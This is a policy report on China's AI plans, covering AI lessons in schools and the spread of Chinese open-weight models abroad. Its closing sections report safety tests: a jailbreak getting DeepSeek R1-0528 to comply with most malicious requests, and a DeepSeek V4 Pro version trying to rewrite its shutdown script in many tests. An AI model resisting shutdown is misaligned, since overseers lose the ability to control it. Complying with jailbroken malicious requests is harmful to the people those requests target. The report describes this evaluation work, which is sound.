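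A broader defence is that some waste is normal in a policy that eventually succeeds. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* makes a version of this argument, based on an earlier industrial plan. That plan had mixed results in aviation and integrated circuits, but it still drove a large expansion of Chinese manufacturing and of its market share at home and abroad. The precedent deserves some weight, but market share shows only that Chinese companies sold more, not whether the same money would have earned more elsewhere. AI also depends most on integrated circuits, one of the earlier plan's weak spots.

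### Data that would show whether the plans work

The most valuable addition would be an annual survey of firms of all sizes, with a fixed definition of AI use. China already has the means to run one, since the National Bureau of Statistics regularly surveys the digital economy, and companies that refuse to answer or submit false data can be fined up to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. Asking firms whether they use AI in production, for which tasks and since when would show whether adoption sped up after August 2025.

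Vouchers offer an even better test, because cities that run out of money must turn some applicants away, and others could allocate vouchers by lottery. If firms that just missed out used as much AI as those that got a voucher, the vouchers paid companies for what they would have done anyway. If the recipients used more, and their scrap rates or output per worker also improved, the policy worked, at least on that scale. For data centres, the government could publish the share of capacity in use by province and construction date, which its monitoring platform should already record.

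Neither Beijing nor Washington currently lets Chinese companies choose their chips freely, so their purchases don't show whether self-reliance has so far produced a competitive industry or only a protected one. This would become clearer if Beijing dropped its approval requirement while American sales continued. The industry would be competitive if developers kept ordering Ascend chips for their largest training runs instead of rushing back to Nvidia.

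## What do AI lessons in Chinese schools achieve?

China's Ministry of Education wants nearly every primary and secondary school to teach some AI by 2030. It has not set a national number of lessons, and the best-known local minimum, eight class hours a year in Beijing's schools, is far too little to train an engineer. Whether the lessons work therefore depends on whether officials want AI specialists, a public that can use the technology sensibly, or young people with the political views they favor. The ministry's documents give some support to each reading.

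### The policy since 2024

The first main document is the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Notice on Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024), which the ministry's general office signed on 18 November and put online two weeks later. The ministry told local education departments to "basically universalize" AI education by 2030. Schools were to teach it mostly through existing subjects such as information technology, science and labour education, and local governments were to pay for equipment and training.

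A school can meet this goal by offering lessons, whether or not its pupils end up understanding AI. News reports tend not to distinguish between the two. A Reuters investigation, *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* (2026), gives the aim as universal AI literacy by 2030, which is much harder to achieve and to check.

In May 2025 a steering committee under the ministry issued two guidelines, one on general AI education and one on generative AI. State media reported them as the ministry's own, but headteachers presumably give a committee's guidance less weight than a ministry notice.

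The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), co-signed by four other central bodies, is dated 2 April 2026 and was published on the ministry's website on 10 April. It applies the AI+ opinions to education. By 2030, China is to have an AI education system for every stage of schooling and another for the general public. All teachers are to receive AI literacy training, but the plan sets no target for pupils' lessons or test results. Much of it covers using AI to run schools and teach other subjects, through automated grading, exam supervision, lesson planning and forecasts of which university courses the economy will need. In late June, the State Council repeated the call for AI teaching "across all educational stages" in a five-year education plan, according to Shanghai Sun's *China to bring AI into every classroom*.

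The newest step, which may matter most to schools, came on 30 November 2026, when the ministry released a framework of 12 AI literacy indicators covering values, knowledge, skills and thinking. Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026) reports that local authorities must now include pupils' AI literacy when they assess schools and evaluate pupils. In 2024, officials had promised only to "explore" including it in pupil evaluations. A ministry official asked schools to judge practical work and warned them not to turn the indicators into another exam. The warning is sensible, but schools have an obvious reason to drill pupils in AI literacy because inspectors will grade the schools on it.

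### Eight hours is a Beijing rule

Beijing's municipal education commission set the requirement of at least eight hours of AI lessons a year in a work plan published in March 2025. It applied to schools in the capital from that autumn, as Xinhua's *Beijing to introduce AI courses across primary, secondary schools* (2025) reported at the time. Many accounts treat the requirement as national. For example, *Newsletter Education* (2026), from the Italian trade agency's Beijing office, said that China would mandate at least eight hours for all students "from first grade through university" from September 2025. The confusion is understandable because journalists often write "Beijing" when they mean the Chinese government.

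Other places have chosen their own number of hours. Hangzhou requires at least ten, according to *AI Lessons for school kids in Hangzhou* (Priyadarshini, 2025). *China's approach to AI Education in Schools* (Australian Department of Education, 2025), a summary by the department's embassy staff, gives the hours for Guangdong province. Guangzhou, the provincial capital, goes further in its education bureau's plan for 2025 to 2027, *关于深化广州市中小学人工智能与教育融合创新的若干措施*.

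| Place | Minimum a year | Total, grades 1–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 8 class hours in every grade | 72 |
| Hangzhou | 10 in every grade | 90 |
| Guangdong | 6 in grades 1–4, 10 in grades 5–9 | 74 |
| Guangzhou | 6 in grades 1–2, one a fortnight in grades 3–8 | about 115, with no minimum for grade 9 |

As of late 2026, the national requirements are older and less demanding than headlines suggest. The education ministry made information technology a separate subject in its 2022 curriculum, and AI is part of the content (*义务教育信息科技课程标准*, 2022). Senior high schools have a similar course. All pupils must therefore be taught something about AI, but the ministry leaves the number of hours to local curriculum guidelines. The new duty to assess AI literacy falls on local authorities and does not specify hours either.

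### Twelve years of lessons, set beside maths

A Beijing pupil who gets the minimum of 8 class hours of AI a year from grade 1 to grade 12 will have 96 in total. In Anhui province, a class hour lasts 40 minutes in primary school and 45 in junior high, according to the Anhui education department's *安徽省义务教育课程实施办法* (2023). If Beijing's lessons are about as long, and senior high lessons also last 45 minutes, the 96 class hours come to 68 hours of teaching. At 30 to 34 lessons a week, 96 lessons would fill roughly three weeks of school.

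Beijing requires at least 72 class hours of AI lessons over the nine years of compulsory schooling, less than 1 per cent of the 9,522 class hours in the national curriculum. Anhui assigns 13 to 15 per cent of the curriculum to maths, or about 1,240 to 1,430 class hours, which is 17 to 20 times Beijing's AI minimum. One district in Jiangsu province publishes its timetable, 武进区政府's *武进区2023—2024学年中小学课程（教学）计划安排*, which includes 980 class hours of maths over the six primary years. At that rate, all twelve years of AI lessons in Beijing would take a little over half as long as one year of primary maths.

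Even the 96 hours may not all be new. Beijing lets schools teach AI inside other subjects, and the Jiangsu district already has one information technology lesson a week from grade 3, about 35 a year. A Beijing school with a similar timetable could satisfy the rule by spending less than a quarter of those lessons on AI, and the national curriculum already called for some of that AI teaching. The rule probably makes the most difference for the youngest children, who have no information technology lessons.

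The figures are minimums, of course. Some schools do far more, and pupils also meet AI in clubs, at home and in other subjects.

### What pupils do at each age

The general guideline of May 2025 sets goals for knowledge, skills, thinking and values at three levels. Primary pupils try out AI, junior high pupils learn how it works and apply it, and senior high pupils design things with it. Huang and Li (2025) reported in the People's Daily article *北京市全域推进人工智能通识教育* that Beijing's education authorities have turned the guideline into a local curriculum and published a first set of 160 lesson packages, each with a video of about 15 minutes, a teaching guide and a worksheet.

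In a fifth-grade class at Ritan Middle School's primary division, which Huang and Li visited, children made faces at a camera and watched software label their expressions as happy, surprised or angry. Their teacher then discussed how to use AI safely. A child can learn from this that the software sorts images into categories, and perhaps that it sometimes makes mistakes, without learning how the software works.

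Hangzhou's junior high curriculum covers the whole process of making and using a model, from handling data to training and then inference, which means using the trained model on something new. For example, pupils might photograph 200 leaves, label each photograph with the species, train a small image classifier on 150 and test it on the other 50. If the classifier labelled every wet leaf a maple, the pupils would have to go back through their data to discover that they had photographed most of the maples on a rainy day. Such a lesson would teach labelling, testing on unseen examples and biased data, and would need little mathematics.

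Senior high pupils at Ritan study the principles of image recognition and try to write programs, such as one that signs people in by their faces. A teacher told Huang and Li that the school might use the pupils' programs on campus. Face recognition raises questions about consent and surveillance that fit the curriculum's ethics component, but a class busy getting its program to work could easily skip them.

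The political content also increases with age. According to the Australian summary, senior high pupils should consider how generative AI affects areas such as national security, and examine "AI sovereignty" within national technology strategies. Pupils elsewhere also debate whether their country depends too much on foreign technology, but in China self-reliance is government policy, and the guideline includes it among the values pupils should acquire.

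### Limits on chatbots

The second guideline of May 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), restricts what pupils and teachers may do:

- Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own. Teachers may use it as a classroom aid.
- Junior high pupils may, "to a moderate extent", examine the logic of what a model produces.
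- Senior high pupils may explore the tools more freely, together with the principles behind them.
- Pupils of any age should not copy AI answers into homework or use AI to cheat in exams.
- Teachers may not let AI replace their teaching or use it directly to answer pupils' questions. They should avoid grading pupils directly on AI output, and must keep personal data and exam questions out of the tools.

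Local education departments are supposed to keep a "whitelist" of approved tools. The guide contains no penalties.

The rule for primary schools restricts only pupils' use of generative AI "independently". At a primary school in Pinggu, on the edge of Beijing, pupils typed sentences from a text about a naughty kitten into an image generator to make a picture. Xinhua's *Beijing launches AI curriculum to empower students* (2025) describes sixth-graders building an AI agent that talks as Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's space programme. Both activities probably comply with the rule because they took place in class with a teacher.

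*Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, opens with Mo Ziqing, a sixth-grader in Shenyang who asks the chatbot Doubao about difficult maths problems instead of just waiting for her teacher. The article presents her as an example of progress, but her case is harder to reconcile with the guide. The guide leaves use at home to her parents, who are to supervise her, but she would be breaking the rule if she used Doubao alone at school.

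The rule for teachers is also unstable. The guide forbids them to use AI to answer questions directly, yet it recommends AI "digital teachers" that answer questions in areas short of staff. Eleven months later, the ministry's action plan promoted automated "grading, question answering, and tutoring" for schools in general. The documents are compatible if a teacher checks everything the AI produces, but rural schools that adopt the tools because they lack teachers are the least able to do this.

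### Universities

The action plan says that "efforts shall be made" to turn AI into a basic course for all university students. Some reports, including China Daily's *China aims to build an AI literacy system* (2026), call this a requirement, but the plan's translated text sets no deadline for individual universities and no number of credits. The same report gives figures from Fudan University in Shanghai, one of the country's best: more than 100 AI courses with over 13,000 students, and 41 dual degrees that combine AI with another subject. Fudan also lets doctoral students take a master's in AI alongside their own discipline. All ten students in the first group came from journalism and communication, so at least part of this expansion is meant for people who will use AI in other fields.

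The ministry has also made it easier to open new degrees. AI education, intelligent audiovisual engineering and digital drama qualified for fast approval in its 2025 list of undergraduate subjects, according to China Policy. A degree in AI education could eventually produce the specialist teachers that schools lack, but students who began one in autumn 2025 will not graduate until 2029.

Enrolment is a poor guide to where graduates end up. A student with an AI degree may join a model developer, maintain software for a bank, emigrate or fail to find related work. CNA's *China's AI talent race is starting younger* (2026) reports that AI talent commands "a huge premium" in pay, so employers seem to want more specialists than they can find. But the premium may reflect competition for a few hundred outstanding researchers and barely raise pay for an average graduate of a new degree course. The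 ministry proposes in the action plan a national platform to match the supply of graduates with demand, which suggests that it is not satisfied with the present match.

### Delivery and results

Beijing introduced the lessons quickly. More than 1,400 schools began them in autumn 2025, covering all 1.83 million pupils in the city, according to *Cultivating Future-Oriented Innovative Talent* (Wu, 2025). Li Yi, the head of the city's education commission, said in April 2026 that every pupil was taking at least eight class hours, and that the "adoption rate of AI" across the city's schools had reached 87.7 per cent by the end of 2025. As with the AI+ targets, it is unclear what this percentage measures. It could be a share of schools, classrooms or teachers, and it might include schools that use AI only for administrative tasks such as timetabling.

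AI lessons are difficult to staff. Most of Beijing's AI teachers come from information technology. Just over 130 of them attended the city's summer training in July 2025, about one for every eleven schools, though the city intended them to pass on what they learned and later sent lecturers round the districts. Other places presumably find staffing harder, because Beijing has more AI companies and universities to draw on than almost anywhere else in China.

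In *How to Effectively Implement Artificial Intelligence Courses in Primary and Secondary Schools*, Mu, Xie and Hu (2026), three education researchers from Guangzhou, list shortages of textbooks, specialist teachers and digital materials, especially for the first four grades. They write that secondary schools in rich cities may have a specialist, but most primary schools and the schools in small towns and villages do not, and many schools lack basic equipment. As remedies, they suggest "unplugged" lessons that teach the ideas without a computer, or collecting old smartphones for pupils to experiment with. Their account of the shortages is based on their knowledge of the field rather than a survey, so it shows what kinds of problem exist but not how many schools have them.

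Children can learn about AI well without computers. When they sort cards by a series of yes-or-no questions, for example, they are building a decision tree. But the teacher needs to understand decision trees, so the shortage of teachers is more serious than the shortage of machines. China had already connected all its primary and secondary schools to the internet by 2020, according to Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026), but internet access alone did not provide teachers who could teach AI.

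At the other extreme is Beijing New Talent Academy, a private boarding school that Reuters visited, which charges $39,000 a year. It has its own AI curriculum and its own classroom model, and a 13-year-old pupil there has built more than 200 apps. *China's AI education push* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this school with rural ones where the new technology means tablets, and quotes a village headmaster as saying, "An AI agent doesn't suffer from fatigue." He has a point if the alternative is an exhausted teacher or none. But the city child then learns to build AI with a specialist's help while the village child learns ordinary subjects from it, and an official count of schools "using AI" would treat the two alike.

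Private spending widens the gap. China Policy reports that TAL Education, a tutoring company that moved into hardware after the government restricted private tuition, sold about 190,000 AI learning machines on major platforms between March and May 2025, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. Parents who can afford coding classes also give their children a head start in competitions. Wang Hansen, a finalist in a national AI contest described in Xinhua's *Chinese youth learning to think with AI* (2026), began programming in second grade and had moved on to the professional language C++ by middle school. Roughly 170,000 pupils entered that contest, fewer than one in a thousand of China's almost 200 million pupils.

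Official accounts of what pupils have learned mainly list lesson hours, participating schools, contest entries and pleased children. The ministry evidently knows this is not enough. According to the summary in Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework for primary and secondary* (2026), the official who presented the November 2026 framework acknowledged "unclear AI literacy goals and a lack of guidance for teaching". If schools did not know what AI literacy was supposed to mean until then, nobody could have measured it consistently in the two years since the notice.

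Some Chinese educators fear that AI could make learning worse. Chu Zhaohui of the National Institute of Educational Sciences, quoted by China Policy, argues that pupils who receive ready-made solutions stop exploring for themselves. Others object to the cost, including Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who complains that many institutions waste money building tools that already exist. Neither criticism is an argument against teaching children about AI. A pupil who knows how a chatbot can go wrong should be less likely to trust it blindly, though this too needs testing.

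### Engineers, competent users or loyal citizens

Officials' own words support reading the policy as a talent pipeline. In the first paragraph of its 2024 notice, the ministry says one purpose is to "build a talent reserve" for new industries. The guide on generative AI mentions national competitiveness and technological self-reliance, and state media regularly present young contest winners as future innovators.

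The timetable does not fit this reading very well. Sixty-eight hours is too little to train an AI engineer, and a government that mainly wanted engineers would do better to spend the time on maths, which China already teaches a lot of, and to concentrate on the most able pupils. Chinese authorities do concentrate on such pupils, but outside the compulsory lessons, through channels including contests, a talent programme for secondary pupils and a youth AI academy in Beijing's Haidian district. The compulsory lessons may still help by letting children without ambitious parents discover that they like the subject. In a country this size, even a small increase in the share of pupils who go on to study AI would mean many people.

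Literacy explains the lessons themselves better. Most of their content is about recognising AI, using it for a purpose and doubting its answers. *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools* (Zou, 2025) quotes Shi Yuan, who runs the information centre at a Beijing primary school: "It's not about making every child an expert." Yao Xiaoying, a Shenzhen headteacher, said much the same at the ministry's press conference in April 2026. All 1,508 pupils at her school have had at least one AI lesson a month since 2021, and she wants them above all to question whether the AI is right. Headteachers at ministry press conferences are not a random sample, but their description matches the published curricula.

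Solid evidence also supports the political reading, most of it in the action plan. The ministry wants developers to build large models for "ideological and political education" and to make an immersive form of it "available at all times". Political education is first on the list of fields for which officials are to assemble national training data. Schools are to keep digital records of pupils, and CSET's editors note that the plan would also make classroom surveillance of teachers and pupils more effective. One motive is to limit foreign influence. China Policy reports that educational AI in China relied heavily on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, before DeepSeek's rise. Miao Fengchun of Beijing Normal University warned that such models could tilt answers towards American and European norms.

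But this evidence is about AI as a teaching tool in every subject. Lessons *about* AI are an inefficient way to indoctrinate pupils, because they take up little time and the Party already has a compulsory course for that purpose. Anhui gives "morality and the rule of law" 6 to 8 per cent of the nine-year timetable, or some 570 to 760 class hours, roughly eight to eleven times Beijing's AI minimum. A chatbot that pupils consult in history, Chinese and politics could influence their opinions far more than a grade 11 discussion of AI sovereignty. Critics worried about political control would do better to examine the approved tools than the AI textbook.

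The evidence suggests that the compulsory hours mainly teach AI literacy, while specialist recruitment happens mostly elsewhere and political education mostly in the software. This is a judgement about the lessons' design, and even well-designed lessons could teach most pupils little, particularly in villages where the teacher is learning the subject too.

### Data that would decide between the readings

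The ministry could use its existing national system for monitoring the quality of compulsory education to give a sample of pupils in every province the same practical test each year. The test could ask them, for example, to find the errors in a chatbot's answer, explain why a classifier failed or decide which personal details to keep out of a prompt. Results for city and village schools, together with the hours actually taught and the teachers' qualifications, would show whether the lessons produce literacy and for whom. Local minimum requirements differ so much that researchers could also compare neighbouring areas with high and low ones. They would need scores from before the rules began, since Hangzhou's children probably already knew more about AI than most.

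To test whether AI lessons feed the talent pipeline, education departments would have to follow pupils into university and work. The idea would gain real support if areas with more AI lessons later sent a larger share of ordinary pupils into AI degrees and jobs than they had before. If nearly all the new specialists were contest winners or came from expensive schools, the compulsory lessons would have contributed little. The evidence will take years to collect. A pupil who entered senior high school in Beijing in autumn 2025 will leave in 2028 with perhaps 24 class hours of AI, and will finish a four-year degree in 2032. The first children to receive the full twelve years of lessons will leave school in 2037.

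The political reading is the easiest to test now. The ministry could publish the security standards and training data for its education models, and the scoring rules for the "values" part of the new framework. Outside researchers could ask the approved classroom tools and ordinary Chinese chatbots the same historical and political questions. If the classroom tools inserted official positions into answers when nobody had asked for them, that would be evidence of indoctrination through AI. If the scoring rules gave more credit for supporting national strategy than for spotting a false answer, that would show that indoctrination had reached the AI lessons too.

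## Is the spread of Chinese models abroad the state's doing?

Chinese officials have encouraged and advertised the spread of Chinese models abroad, but there is little evidence so far that they caused it. Private companies publish the models best known abroad: DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. Most are open-weight, and the Chinese government counts them towards its promise to make AI an international public good. But both the companies that release them and the foreigners who use them have good commercial reasons to do so.

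### Downloading a model or renting it

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A user can download them from a site such as Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, and run the model on its own machines. The user's data then stay on those machines, and the developer cannot take the model back. The user can also fine-tune the model by training it further on the user's own examples, such as letters to a tax office. Many users instead pay for API access and send each question to a computer that belongs to the developer or to another company hosting the same weights.

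The largest models are free to download but not to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, about the combined memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Few government offices in poor countries own that much hardware, so most have to rent the model or choose a much smaller one. One of Alibaba's smallest models, Qwen 1.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters and fits on a phone. The USCC reports that by January 2026 developers had built more derivative models on it than on any other model on Hugging Face.

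Renting Kimi takes almost no effort. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried the model on its launch day with one typed command, using software that works with any service in OpenAI's format. A company that already uses an American model in that format can switch by changing the address, the password and the model's name. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Kimi is therefore cheaper than only the most expensive American models. 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, reports that Kimi costs $2.11 per task, 2.8 times less than Opus 5.5, but is slower and gives longer answers.

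Singapore is a good example of how a Chinese model comes to be adopted abroad. AI Singapore, a national programme, works on models for Southeast Asia's many languages. It chose Qwen, which already supported 119 languages and had been trained by Alibaba on 36 trillion tokens at the company's own expense. With Alibaba's help, AI Singapore adapted Qwen to the region and released the result, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, in late 2025. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes the model as well received by local users but gives no user numbers.

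Singapore is rich, so the model's value to poorer countries depends on whether Indonesian or Vietnamese organisations adopt it. But the case shows that adoption can come well before diplomacy. AI Singapore was building on a Chinese model the year before Singapore's government received its invitation to WAICO and began considering it.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. DeepSeek's models of that period used a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token, and other developers adopted it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, less than 4 per cent. The whole model must still fit in memory, but each answer needs far less computation.

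The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several later releases. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The AI news site Signal and Syntax summarised CAISI's earlier result for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | Release | Standing at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model (CAISI) |
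| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models (Signal and Syntax) |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026, weights by 27 July | In the top three of the Vals Index, after two Claude models (Chatham House) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026, weights 4 November | 55 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for the leader (Willison) |

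The lead among Chinese developers changes hands often. In late April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 tied for first place among open-weight models with one from the phone maker Xiaomi, six points behind GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap to three points in October. EconoTimes reports that by early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Its score had fallen from 55 to 46 or 47, so the testers have probably changed their scale, which may explain some of the wider gap.

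Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. The most recent comparison in its *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best of them.

Public tests may overstate these models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming, but on a software test that CAISI built itself, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are therefore probably at least half a year behind the best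 American ones, though that hardly matters to a customer who wants letters translated or invoices sorted.

### Why companies give their models away

American laboratories keep the weights of their best models closed to protect their premium prices. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, attributes this to incentives, not scientific ability. A Chinese developer with few foreign customers has less to lose. Publishing the weights attracts the attention of programmers worldwide and reassures foreign customers, such as banks, that would never send their records to a server in China. It also gets around the developer's shortage of chips, because foreign hosts supply the computing power.

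None of this needs a government's order. Google, Meta and Nvidia have all published open-weight models too, and nobody attributes those to Washington.

Moonshot seems to be protecting its income. It sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before releasing the weights, a delay that a state concerned only with spreading Chinese technology would have no reason to want. It also charges double for a faster version. It released Kimi K3 under its own licence, as TechInformed reports, whereas DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which permits almost anything.

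DeepSeek gives loftier reasons for releasing open weights. In a risk policy published on 3 December 2026, it argues that they speed up academic research, encourage economic innovation and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). These reasons are weak evidence about the state's role, though they may well be sincere, because a company under official pressure to publish would probably give the same ones.

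García Herrero objects that nobody can charge much for a model anyone can copy. This would matter here if it left the companies dependent on public money, but Z.ai's record fits that only partly. Its revenue was just $105 million in 2025, though it had doubled every year since 2022. Investors valued the company at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at $65 billion by mid-July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. García Herrero described listed Chinese AI companies as unattractive investments that summer. Z.ai's shareholders evidently disagreed, though they may have been expecting future state support as much as future customers.

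Low prices may also be partly due to "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of this and of using fraudulent accounts to collect the answers on a large scale. The USCC treats the accusation as established and extends it to Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, though OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with an interest in the matter. If they are right, American companies' spending on research has helped make Chinese models cheap. The USCC also observes that Chinese leaders have pressed companies to use domestic chips but have not pressed them over training methods, which amounts to tolerating distillation rather than directing it.

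### What the state adds

The State Council's AI+ opinions tell officials to support open-source communities, set up rewards for contributors and "develop internationally influential open-source projects". The five-year plan also supports an open-source ecosystem. These clauses give officials a reason to favour companies that publish their weights, but they do not require any company to publish them.

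DeepSeek published R1 three months before Xi told the Politburo that AI could be an international public good, and seven months before the AI+ opinions, so Beijing seems to have adopted a success that it had not planned. The timing does not settle the question, however, because the USCC traces official support for open source back to the 2017 plan, and DeepSeek's founders already knew that openness would not get them into trouble.

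Promotion is the state's most visible contribution. Moonshot showed Kimi K3 at WAIC as Xi opened the conference and pledged support for open-source models. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, think the overlap between openness and the official message is "not necessarily by geopolitical design". Any company would also want to show a new product at a trade fair full of foreign delegates. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster went further and wrote of exploring "another order" built on open-source AI. State newspapers report each new download record and weekly ranking.

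Diplomacy and infrastructure could matter more than publicity. Huawei and Alibaba sell cloud services abroad, and Huawei also sells telecoms networks. A ministry that buys a Chinese data centre may take the model that comes with it without comparing it with others. If state loans or aid helped fund the data centre, they would also have helped spread the model. But Microsoft and Google also sell models together with cloud services, and the Trump administration wants to export American AI in complete packages, so bundling alone does not distinguish a state campaign from ordinary salesmanship.

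### Why a download is not a user

Alibaba's Qwen models had nearly one billion cumulative downloads by August 2026, according to Chatham House, which cites the South China Morning Post. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads for all Chinese open models. These figures don't measure how many people use the models. A server may download the same model each time it restarts, and an engineer may try ten versions and keep none, but one copy can also serve a million customers.

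Shares of downloads are a little more informative than totals, because repeated downloads inflate everyone's totals. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). But American companies do not offer their strongest models for download, so they barely feature in this comparison.

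One measure of use is traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account. In the week of 3 to 9 August 2026, Chinese models on OpenRouter handled 34.25 trillion tokens and American models 9.17 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). By mid-November, the Chinese total had reached 119.1 trillion a week.

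That comes to 17 trillion tokens a day, whereas People's Daily puts daily use within China at over 500 trillion. OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices, and its figures exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT in a browser and every large company with a direct contract. The figures are also volatile. In that same August week, use of the top DeepSeek model roughly quadrupled and American models' total more than doubled.

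The best national evidence comes from South Korea. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that accounts based in the country published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 (reported in Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*). Of these, 49.3 per cent were based on Chinese models, 35.9 per cent on American models and 14.9 per cent on South Korean ones. Qwen alone was the basis for 864. The Chinese share was 1.2 per cent in 2023 and 22 per cent in 2025.

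The 49.3 per cent figure is not a market share, because one enthusiast can publish dozens of variants that nobody uses, and companies keep their most valuable models private. The speed of the change is harder to dismiss. South Korea is an American ally with its own AI companies, and Beijing has no obvious way to make South Korean programmers prefer Qwen. In South Korea, at least, price and quality explain the spread better than policy does.

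A survey of ordinary people would come closer to counting users, but it would miss some users of Chinese models. Someone who talks to a Korean start-up's assistant built on Qwen will give the start-up's name and may not know that the assistant uses Qwen.

### Political answers and retraining

A Chinese company can censor its model in two ways. It can filter the answers of its hosted service, for example by deleting a reply about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre as it appears. It can also train the model to avoid such questions or repeat the official line. The filter doesn't affect foreigners who download the weights and run the model themselves, but the model they run still has that training.

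CAISI tested for this in September 2025 by comparing DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with American models. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's own filters did not affect the results. The DeepSeek models still echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI warned that censorship and weak security could pose risks to developers and consumers.

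A US government agency has an interest in that result, though anyone can download the same weights and repeat the test. The ratio is also weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would notice, and it may not hold for newer models. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, nine months later, covered capability, security and misuse but not political answers.

Retraining can remove at least some of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further on questions the original evaded. By the company's own assessment, the new version answered them and reasoned as well as before. But Perplexity had set out to change these answers. A hospital that fine-tunes Qwen to summarise patients' notes has no reason to expect the model's political answers to change. A school system that wants to use a Chinese model for history lessons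 should test it on history, in the language the pupils will use.

### Resistance to misuse

In the same September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common "jailbreak", wording meant to get round a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8 per cent.

GLM-5.2 did better in 2026, though on different tests. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests CAISI gave it, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. None of the 31 publicly known methods for hijacking an AI agent worked on it. But when CAISI set it ten practical tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, without stating any ill intent, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

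*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and were less of an obstacle than those of the American models. The testers had switched off some of the American safeguards to see what the models could do, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what the public can get from each product.

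Refusals are a weak barrier for anyone who hosts the weights, because a skilled user can remove them. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek therefore now tests models intended for open release without the protections of its online service. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, evaluated a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at DeepSeek's request and published the results in November 2026. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12 per cent with them.

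Moonshot has tried another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, deliberately limiting its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Restoring a missing skill should be harder than removing a model's refusals, but outside testers would have to confirm how much of the skill is missing.

### Bans on the app, not the weights

Foreign governments began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices, and South Korea halted new downloads until April, by which time DeepSeek had changed its privacy policy. China's foreign ministry replied that Beijing never asks companies to collect or store data illegally, and accused other governments of invoking national security too broadly. The ministry did not say what Chinese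 law allows the authorities to demand, which was the foreign regulators' concern.

These measures mostly concerned data sent to China. They do not affect a model that a foreign company runs on its own machines. In South Korea, for example, the regulator suspended the DeepSeek app early in 2025, but over the next year and a half Chinese models became developers' most common starting point.

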